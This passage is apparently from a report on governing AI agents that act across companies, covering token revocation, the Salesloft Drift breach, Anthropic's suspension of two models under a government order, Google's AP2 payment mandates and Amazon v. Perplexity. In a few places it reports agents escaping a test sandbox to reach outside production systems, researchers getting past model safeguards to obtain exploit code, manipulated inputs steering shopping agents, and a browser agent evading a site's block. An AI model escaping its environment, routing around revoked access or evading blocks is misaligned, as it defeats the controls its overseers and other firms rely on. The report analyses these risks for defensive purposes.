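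Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before it commits to the final deal, and that the buyer have a cooling-off period in which to withdraw. That period would give a person time to catch the error even if every automatic check had failed. The AGNTCY project's identity software for agents checks an administrator's policy each time an agent calls a tool, so a policy change can take effect at the next call without waiting for a new token. This would have worked in the hardware purchase if placing the order was itself a tool call that the policy covered.

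### Where cross-company standards stood in late 2026

Published standards already existed for exchanging tokens, revoking them, checking them with the issuer and sending alerts. There was no settled standard for combining these across a chain of companies, though several groups were working on parts of the problem.

Before A's agent can get a token from B, B's issuer has to identify the agent. According to AGNTCY, somebody usually registers the agent at the partner's authorisation server, exchanges a secret and keeps the registration up to date. A firm with five agents and twenty partners would need a hundred registrations. The draft *Client ID Metadata Documents* would make the agent's identifier a web address that the agent's owner controls, where the partner's server could read the agent's details and public keys. In August 2026 it was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force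 (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, but MCP's authorisation rules already recommended it for firms that had not registered with each other.

Other IETF drafts deal with the history in the actor record. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that agents increasingly act for people across organisational boundaries, but existing standards give no consistent way to represent the parties. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), of Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, find in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange lacks common rules for preserving and validating the delegation path. They propose six formats, which differ in how much of the path each firm discloses. Few firms might adopt a format that required full disclosure, because B may not want A to know every supplier it uses.

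A record that looks complete can also be false. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a companion to McGuinness's draft, points out that a service has to trust the latest issuer to have copied the earlier names faithfully. If C's issuer dropped B's agent from the record, the service could not tell. The companion draft proposes independently signed evidence from each earlier step.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that an outside identity provider or a security tool could send to an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens. This would get around the rule that only the application holding a token can ask for its revocation. But if the recruiter is the user, stopping one agent this way would also end her own sessions and cut off every other agent working for her, and she would have to log in again before anyone could get a new token.

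These were proposals from individuals and small groups, and the IETF had not adopted them as standards. Such drafts lapse after about six months unless renewed. The February version of Parecki's draft was due to expire in August 2026, the April version of McGuinness's in November, and the June version of Prasad and colleagues' in mid-December.

AGNTCY said that no standard yet tied a token to a particular A2A task. If A cancels B's task, the tokens B's agent obtained for it can remain valid until they expire or somebody revokes them. AGNTCY has sketched a token that would contain the task's identifier, the permitted action and the service it affects, and that would expire when the task ended. It was not issuing such tokens in August 2026. Reid and colleagues add that the large vendors run separate identity systems, and that no organisation clearly has the job of making them work together.

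South and colleagues had proposed a more general credential in January 2025. It would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted the permissions the agent needs. The user would sign the credential, which would contain the agent's identifier and properties, its permissions and the contexts in which they apply, and information about the user. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, so services could keep most of their existing systems. South and colleagues also outline a way to translate permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and people can audit.

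Stating an agent's properties in its credential can help people oversee it. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials that don't state its limitations. The portal gives it the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text. It produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard note saying that it has not used all the available information. If the credential had stated that the agent could read only text, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

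B's overseers would learn more about A's agent from the credential than from an ordinary token. A's recruiter would learn as much about B's agent only if B presented a similar credential in return. South and colleagues call for agents to verify each other in this way, and give the example of a hospital's agent submitting claims to an insurer's agent. But even a verified agent can keep working after its access has ended.

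### What withdrawing access cannot do

Withdrawing access does not stop work that needs no further access. Once B's agent has fetched the CV, it can write to every employer on the list without going back to A's document store. If A then revokes the agent's token, the agent may not detect the change. A can reduce this problem by making outside agents fetch each item only when they need it, but then B's agent makes more requests and B's work stops whenever A's systems fail.

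A also cannot revoke credentials that belong to B, so it had no token to revoke when B's agent wrote to the applicant's manager. B could have blocked its own agent's access to email. B's email provider or model supplier could have suspended B's account, but that would probably have interrupted B's work for other customers too.

Withdrawing a credential also works only if the agent has no other way in. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents trying to solve a security benchmark exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment. They gained internet access and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find anything that would help them finish. Such an agent might respond to a revoked token by looking for another route to the same file.

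Nor does revocation undo anything. If C's agent has already fetched the certificate, C still has the copy.

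## Two cut-offs imposed by platforms and governments

Companies outside a delegation chain can also stop an agent in it if they control something the agent needs. The platform that holds the agent's data can refuse its access tokens, and the agent's model supplier can refuse its requests. In August 2025, Salesforce and Google refused tokens from Drift, a sales chat agent. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from every customer. Drift reached its customers' data as an ordinary connected application, and Anthropic supplied models to agents that other firms ran, so neither case was an A2A chain.

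### How Salesloft and Salesforce cut off Drift

Drift is a chatbot for corporate websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. Each connection gave Drift OAuth tokens for that company's account, so Salesloft held tokens for a great many companies. In 2025 an intruder broke into Salesloft's systems and stole the tokens.

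The thefts began no later than 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant. The intruder, not the chat agent, copied large amounts of data out of Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems.

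Estimates of the number of victims differ. SC Media reported that the attack affected more than 700 organisations. BeyondMachines attributes that figure to Google and describes those organisations as "potentially impacted". It also says that Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers". Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, also put the number in the hundreds, so Salesforce may have meant a small share of its customer base.

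On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. This cut the connection for every customer without any of them having to agree first. But the cut-off came 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last, so the intruder may already have finished. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, the intruder spent days studying Cloudflare's account, then copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August.

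### Who knew, and who could have acted

Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue that day. It asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security points out, did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August that it was among the victims. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, learned of the problem the same day, disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens.

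Any customer could have disconnected Drift from its own account earlier but had no reason to. The intruder's tokens were valid, so the requests appeared to come from an application that the customer had approved. Someone who knew what to look for could have found signs in the logs, because Drift's genuine traffic came from a fixed set of network addresses. In a notice on its *Trust Center*, Salesloft later advised partners to treat successful connections from any other address as suspect.

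Salesforce could see more of what the intruder was requesting than its customers could. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to check their own logs and to open a support case with Salesforce to obtain the specific queries. Even with those queries, Salesforce's staff would have needed to know what each customer used Drift for to tell an improper request from an unusual one.

The first cut-off, at Salesforce, also had no effect on the tokens for Drift's email product, because Google had issued them. On 20 August Salesloft assured customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the issue did not affect them. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had used the email tokens to open mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection 19 days after the intruder opened the mail.

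A third group of connections used API keys that customers managed themselves. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but it had to ask these customers to revoke each key at the company that had issued it. If a customer missed the request, its keys still worked.

### What stopped for customers whose data was safe

The companies then went much further than revoking stolen tokens.

| Service | Who cut it off | When | Restored |
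|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's connection to Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens; Salesforce later disabled the connection | 20 and 27 August | Still disabled in early September |
| Drift's connection to Google Workspace | Google | 28 August | Disabled pending investigation |
| Connection between Salesloft's main sales platform and Salesforce | Salesforce | 28 August | From 7 September, one customer at a time |
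| Drift itself | Salesloft | 5 September | 16 September |

Salesforce's *Security Advisories* describe the disconnection of all Salesloft products on 28 August as a precaution. Salesloft says that Salesforce "elected" to do this, so Salesforce made the decision without a request from Salesloft. Salesloft's main platform was separate from Drift, and Mandiant later found no evidence that the intruder had done more than limited reconnaissance there.

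Customers of that platform could still phone and email prospects and import contacts from a spreadsheet. But their activity no longer reached Salesforce, changes stopped syncing between the two systems, and automatic rules that relied on Salesforce updates did not run. Pages for deals and sales forecasts showed old data or nothing. When Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, the chatbot disappeared from customers' websites.

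Salesloft's other AI agents kept working. The company told customers that its agents for researching accounts and people, personalising emails and identifying buyers would use the data they had already copied from Salesforce and new activity recorded in Salesloft. Its deal summary agent would work from the last copy. If a salesperson recorded in Salesforce on 29 August that a deal had fallen through, the agent could still summarise it as active.

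A precaution this broad is easier to defend given how little anyone knew at the time. On 20 August, Salesloft had asked administrators to reconnect Drift, before investigators had established how the intruder got in. Mandiant later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so administrators who followed that advice gave new tokens to a system that was not yet secure. Salesforce protected them from that risk by disabling the connection a week later.

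Restoring service took longer than cutting it off. Cybersecurity Dive reported in early September that Salesforce had reconnected Salesloft's main platform but was keeping Drift disabled. Salesforce and Salesloft records had diverged during the disconnection, and Salesloft's staff had to help each customer reconcile them before turning synchronisation back on. Salesloft's status page, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 29 October, two months after the disconnection.

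### Why Anthropic cut off every customer

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21pm Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control order covering both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order reached people living in the United States because export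 law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology there as an export to that person's home country.

The order did not cover US citizens, but Anthropic cut them off too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. Many requests also came through other companies' products, from those companies' users. Anthropic's older models stayed available to everyone.

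IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notice, is timed at 12:50am UTC, about three and a half hours after the company received the letter ordering the cut-off. Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a copy of Amazon's notice.

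It is disputed whether Fable 5 had a fault that needed stopping. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that they could do the same. The company complied but objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

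On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and global access returned the next day, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. While access was suspended, companies that sold access to the model could not tell their customers what to plan for. Vercel, which routes requests to many models, said in its notice *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" access would return.

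### Whether customers' agents moved to other models

Some agents moved to another model automatically, and others stopped. The outcome depended largely on the software between the agent and Anthropic.

Developers who called Fable 5 directly got an error. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* quotes a message from Claude's official X account telling them to switch their integrations to other Claude models. An agent without a substitute model stopped working when its next request failed. In Anthropic's own products, new sessions opened on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, so users in the middle of long jobs had to start new sessions.

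Some platforms left users to choose a replacement model. GitHub had offered Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, including an agent that works in the cloud. It suspended the model throughout Copilot and told customers which other Claude models were still available (GitHub, 2026). At GitLab, another software-development platform, users who had selected Fable 5 for the agent chat received errors. GitLab's incident record, *2026-06-13* (2026), shows that engineers removed the model from the service to stop the errors, but users still had to select a replacement manually.

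Cosmic makes software for managing website content. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, a post on the company's website that also promotes its product, Spiro (2026) writes that Cosmic moved all its customers' agents that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, with no downtime and no action by customers. After 1 July these agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless a customer switched them back. A restriction of less than three weeks could therefore change an agent's model indefinitely.

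An automatic switch keeps an agent running, but the new model may do the job worse or behave differently. A writer at ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, had a development workflow that made good progress on Fable 5 but stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate. The research firm Gartner advised companies not to rely on automatic fallback, but to decide which work could use an approved alternative and pause any that could not tolerate lower quality, changed safety behaviour or different use of tools. Cosmic's customers had uninterrupted service, but they did not decide which work could move to another model.

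Companies may also have trouble finding out which model did the work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to record when they lost access and which substitute they used, and to check whether any vendor might still be sending requests to a suspended model. Even after Fable 5's return, an agent set to use it can have some of its steps done by another model. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

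### The same cut-offs in the hiring chain

Suppose B's background-check agent had been running on Fable 5 on 12 June and had emailed two of an applicant's three former employers. Without a substitute model, it would have stopped before emailing the third and could not have processed replies from the first two. A's recruiter would have seen the task marked "failed" if B's software reported the error, or "working" if it did not.

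If B had used automatic fallback, as Cosmic did, the recruiter would probably have noticed nothing. B's agent would have finished the report on a different model, and A2A would not have required B to tell her. Any tests A ran on B's service before signing the contract would have been of the old model.

Anthropic would not have needed to know about the applicant in either case. GitHub told its customers that Anthropic kept Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, so Anthropic could have read what B's agent sent to the model. But those messages might not have shown that the job came from A or that C had the applicant's certificate. These details were irrelevant to the order, which applied to the models regardless of how they were used. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main platform because of who owned it, without finding anything wrong with what the platform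 was doing.

The recruiter could therefore lose B's service for reasons unrelated to her applicant. If A kept its applications on an outside platform, that platform might disconnect B after a breach of another of B's products, as Salesforce did with Salesloft. A would have no say in the decision and might learn of it only when its background checks stopped arriving.

For the same reason, neither kind of cut-off would help her much if she wanted to stop B's agent from sending one email. She would first have to find out which company supplied B's model and persuade it to act. Withdrawing the model from everyone would be disproportionate, and an agent with automatic fallback would switch to another model and continue. Suspending B's account would stop the agent from switching to another model from the same supplier, but not to a rival's.

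## The Agent Payments Protocol: what a signed mandate proves

The firms in the hiring chain have contracts with their direct partners, but an online shop may know nothing about the company whose agent sends it an order or the person the agent is buying for. Payment systems are designed for a person who clicks "buy" on a trusted website. If an agent has misread its instructions, or an attacker has tricked it, its order can look just like one the shopper wanted.

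Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give shops and payment firms evidence of what the shopper approved. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a person authorised an agent to buy. AP2 can run as an extension of A2A. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, and further work has moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. For *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to test and had to build their own, so there was little evidence by August 2026 of how AP2 works with real shops and banks.

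### Who signs and who checks

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and places the order, and the merchant sells them. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, manages the shopper's payment details. The merchant's payment processor collects the money. The fifth role is the trusted surface, the screen on which the shopper reads and approves a mandate. It can be part of a wallet, a browser or the shopping app, but no language model may run it. AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires conventional code to do all the checks.

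Each purchase needs two mandates. Each can be open, setting limits for a future order, or closed, authorising one finished order.

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The merchant | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| What the open version can limit | Items, quantities and merchants | Price, total budget, payees, payment methods and dates |
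| What the closed version authorises | One order | One exact payment for that order |

If the shopper is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs the finished order, including the price. The trusted surface shows her the order. When she approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, the surface produces two signed closed mandates. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed order. Any change to the order would change the hash, so nobody can use the mandates for a different basket. According to the specification, an ordinary web checkout could often replace this procedure.

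If she won't be present, she approves two open mandates before she leaves. They contain the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them. Once the agent has an order that fits the open mandates, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones.

The merchant must check the signatures, compare the hash with the order it signed, and confirm that the order meets the limits in the open checkout mandate. The credential provider must check the price and payee before it releases a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase. The payment processor then checks that the token belongs to this order. A checker that doesn't recognise a limit must treat that limit as failed. These rules, like A2A's, impose no legal duty.

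A mandate "signed by the user" may actually be signed by the company that provides the agent. AP2 allows this once the company's trusted surface has obtained the shopper's consent. The sample open mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* use a key labelled as the agent provider's. A mandate signed this way proves that the provider vouches for the shopper's approval. The merchant has to trust the provider's word, even though in a dispute the provider may want to show that its agent did nothing wrong.

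AP2 has no rules for passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. If a general assistant hands the purchase to a specialist agent at another firm, the specialist can't use a mandate that contains the assistant's key. The shopper would have to approve a new mandate, or the assistant would have to sign the final order.

### A $199 pair of shoes

The documentation's sample purchase is a pair of limited-edition gold trainers in a women's size 9. The open mandates name the shoes and one merchant, set a $200 cap, and expire an hour after signing. Suppose the shopper signs at 10:00 and goes into a meeting, and the shoes go on sale at 10:30.

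At 10:31 the agent asks for the shoes and the merchant signs an order for $199. The agent signs the closed mandates and sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the $199 price against the $200 cap and releases a payment token. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant confirms that these are the right shoes, and its processor takes the payment. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

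The credential provider would have had to refuse a $205 order. It would also have had to refuse a $199 order at 11:01, because the mandate had expired. The cap is in the payment mandate, and the merchant doesn't need to know about it. That protects the shopper, since a merchant that knew her limit could charge her all of it.

The cap works only if every firm reads it in the same unit, and the documentation is inconsistent. It defines the cap in cents, so the sample has 20000 for $200, but another example has 100.50. A credential provider that read 20000 as dollars would approve a $20,000 purchase.

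A faulty agent might also try to buy two pairs within the hour, each under $200. AP2 bars the agent from presenting the mandate again unless the first attempt has been rejected. It relies on conventional code in the shopping agent to enforce that rule. Payment firms may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves enough time for the task. An agent waiting for a price to fall may need weeks. A mandate can also allow repeat purchases, such as one a month for a year within a total budget, and the payment firms then have to track what the agent has spent.

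### The shopper changes her mind

Suppose the shopper decides at 10:20 that she doesn't want the shoes. AP2 recommends that shopping agents give people a way to manage their active mandates. If her agent does, she can cancel the mandate, the agent never signs an order, and no other company needs to be told.

If the agent ignores her, her open mandates will still pass every required check until 11:00, because AP2 defines no message for telling merchants or payment firms that a shopper has withdrawn a mandate. The agent's provider could still stop the purchase if it controls the agent's signing key. It would control the key if it followed AP2's suggestion to have conventional code check each closed mandate before signing. She could also contact her wallet or bank, but whether it could block the payment in time would depend on its own procedures.

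| Stage | Who can still prevent the purchase |
|---|---|
| The agent is looking for the shoes | The shopper, through her agent; the agent's provider, by blocking the signing key; the credential provider, by refusing a token |
| The agent has signed, but has no payment token | The credential provider |
| The agent has a token, but the merchant has not taken payment | The merchant, by declining the order; the payment firms, by invalidating the token |
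| The merchant has taken payment and issued a receipt | Nobody; the shopper needs a refund |

The middle two stages may last only seconds. In the documentation's sample, the agent signed the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the open mandates were created, and signed the closed checkout mandate six seconds later. A shopper who wants to cancel should therefore assume she has to do so before the agent finds the shoes.

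She also has no right under AP2 to make anyone act in those two stages. The documentation mentions invalidating tokens only as a defence against an agent that spends the same mandate twice. A merchant that is unsure what she wants can return an error and ask her to approve the final order. The first version of AP2 gives the example of a concert with three kinds of seat that all fit the buyer's instructions. The merchant may ask which she prefers, which gives her a chance to refuse, or it may sell her the cheapest without asking.

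After payment, she depends on the merchant's terms. The order in the sample includes 30-day returns and is signed by the merchant, so she could return the shoes and prove that the merchant had agreed to take them back.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Google's clearest answer about who is responsible for a wrong purchase concerns a shopper who was present to approve it. *Agent Factory Recap* (Lador, 2025) describes a conversation with Prateek Dudeja, a product manager for AP2, about someone who wanted teal shoes but approved a basket with blue ones. Dudeja said the shopper is responsible because the merchant has signed evidence that she saw and approved the blue pair.

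That reasoning doesn't apply to a shopper who was away during the purchase. *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a $380 flight to Denver International when its user meant a regional airport. The purchase is within every limit she signed, but she never saw the ticket. A limit on the destination airport would have prevented the mistake, if she had thought to set one.

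Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, makes a broader criticism in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026). His example is an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel says AP2 provides records that can show the user's limits and what each party was told, but that it doesn't settle who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence, or how anyone retrieves it.

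The specification places dispute resolution, retention and retrieval outside its scope. According to AP2's FAQ, the protocol aims to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish liability. A card network could compare the mandate the user signed with the details of the dispute. This division of labour is reasonable, since card networks already have rules for disputed charges and a technical standard can't overrule them. But the shopper with the Denver ticket still has to wait for each network to make a rule for such cases.

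The first version of AP2 proposed that responsibility should nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on an AI agent only if the agent made a decisive choice that was wrong. An agent has no money, so somebody would still have to decide whether its provider pays. That version also listed the evidence for common disputes, including those over a wrong item that the user had approved and an item that broke her signed limits. The list didn't cover a purchase that was within her limits but that she had never seen and didn't want.

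Evidence about such a purchase may even have become harder to find. In the first version, the mandate for an absent shopper included the agent's understanding of her request in ordinary language. Version 0.2 defines fields for items, merchants, prices and dates, but none for that description. Luitel recommends that providers keep the original request so that investigators can compare it with the limits the agent drew up. AP2 allows this but doesn't require it.

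An attacker can exploit the same gap between what a shopper wants and what she signs. Aviv and colleagues point out that mandates protect a transaction only after signing. Someone who manipulates the product data or messages that reach the agent beforehand may obtain a properly signed mandate for a purchase the shopper didn't intend. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent such manipulation, and rely on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. That works well for the shoes, because the agent can buy only one product from one merchant for at most $200. Looser limits would allow more damage from an attacker or an honest mistake.

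Others were working on the evidence too. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let the companies involved in a payment find out what the consumer had authorised. Companies don't routinely share this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for users under limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, it would not expressly require companies to link their records of the same purchase.

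### Attaching terms to the payment

A mandate identifies the goods and the price, but the outcome of a dispute may depend on the seller's other terms. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that resolves disputes outside court, launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger. Google and IBM are among its founding contributors.

A seller posts a file at a standard web address, and the file links to the seller's legal terms. The terms can specify which law applies and how the parties will resolve disputes. Before committing, the buyer's agent fetches the terms for the transaction and checks them against the fingerprint the seller quoted, which is a hash of the exact text. If the agent accepts, the fingerprint goes into the payment record and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the parties later disagree about what the terms were, either side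 can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the one in the record.

In the shoe example, this would stop the merchant from changing "30-day returns" to "all sales final" after the purchase and claiming that the new terms had always applied. If the original terms were "all sales final", the shopper would have proof of those terms. The merchant can still set whatever terms it likes, and the shopper's agent may accept them without her reading them.

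The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* acknowledges that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable and can't delay or block a payment. The association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents* adds that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes or disputes over an agent's authority. The law already recognises contracts that software forms without human review, but a court or arbitrator would still have to decide whether this agent could bind this shopper. The association sells arbitration services, so it has an interest in such disputes going to arbitration.

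## Duties of a firm that receives requests from another company's agent

B can reject or accept a request from A's agent. If B accepts, it may enter a contract and take on duties over the applicant's data. Most of the relevant law is older than today's AI agents, and courts have only begun to apply it to them. The best-known dispute so far, between Amazon and the start-up Perplexity, is about whether a company can block another company's agent.

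### The right to refuse

A private business can generally choose whom it deals with, but competition law sometimes requires a dominant company to serve others, discrimination law forbids some reasons for refusing, and the receiving firm may have promised in a contract to take the other company's requests. Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, a company that has agreed to carry out one transaction electronically may refuse to carry out others that way. It cannot waive this right by contract.

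B can easily refuse a request under A2A, because its server checks who is calling and can mark the task "rejected". Refusing is harder on a website built for people, where an agent using a browser can look like any other visitor.

### Amazon's attempts to keep out Perplexity's agent

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant works in the user's Amazon account, so it can also place orders.

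Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon still put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Its complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

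In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon also complained that the Assistant worsened service by not offering to add products to an existing delivery. Amazon may have had a commercial motive too, since software that shops for people may ignore adverts. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion in a year.

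Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers played an active role because they directed the Assistant inside password-protected accounts. Perplexity replied that its computers had never contacted Amazon's, and that any intention to enter those accounts was the user's. Perplexity also argued in its appeal brief, quoted in Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), that the agent acted no differently from a person using a browser.

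On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. But Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended it, so it never took effect.

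### Why the appeal court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), another law firm's analysis, sets out the reasoning. The judges found that the browser on the user's machine, not Perplexity, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. They concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, rather than Perplexity using the Assistant to get in. The Assistant could not itself have "accessed" anything, because the statute applies to persons and the Assistant is a tool.

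The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused. The CFAA creates crimes as well as civil claims, so if the Assistant's visits counted as hacking, customers who sent it might have committed a crime too.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade them either. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), they reasoned that users would blame the Assistant for any bad choices it made, because those users had decided to use it.

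The ruling does not require Amazon to admit anyone. It covers only the meaning of "access" in the two hacking statutes, as applied to this agent, and leaves open claims in contract and tort (civil wrongs outside contract). A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to control access through its user terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon has claims against Perplexity's customers instead. He also expects courts to examine what each agent's supplier does for its users. A supplier that does too much could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the responsible party itself.

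Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are entitled to guard against the "rogue actions" of agents and are best placed to do so (MLex, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

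| What Amazon did | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put up a technical barrier | 19 August 2025 | Comet was back within 24 hours, according to Amazon |
| Sent a cease-and-desist letter | 31 October 2025 | Comet kept shopping |
| Won an injunction | 9 March 2026 | The order never took effect, and the appeal court cancelled it on 4 August |
| Asked the appeal court to reconsider | 18 August 2026 | The court refused on 10 September |
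| Filed an amended complaint | 21 September 2026 | The case continued in the district court |

Thirteen months after the first barrier, no court order had stopped Comet for even a day. Amazon moved much faster against Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and on the evening of 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up stating that an unauthorised agent had broken Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, but Amazon evidently found another way to recognise it. TechSpot adds that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

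### Whether the ruling covers agents that call each other

Amazon v. Perplexity concerns an agent that uses a website. No court appears to have ruled on a case in which two companies' AI agents dealt with each other. The Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what an AI agent does.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may not help A if A's agent keeps calling B after B has told it to stop. Under A2A, A's server contacts B's server directly, with no user's computer in between. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that a court could still find that a company accessed another's system if their servers communicate directly or if the company controls its agent more closely. B might therefore have a stronger hacking claim against A than Amazon had against Perplexity.

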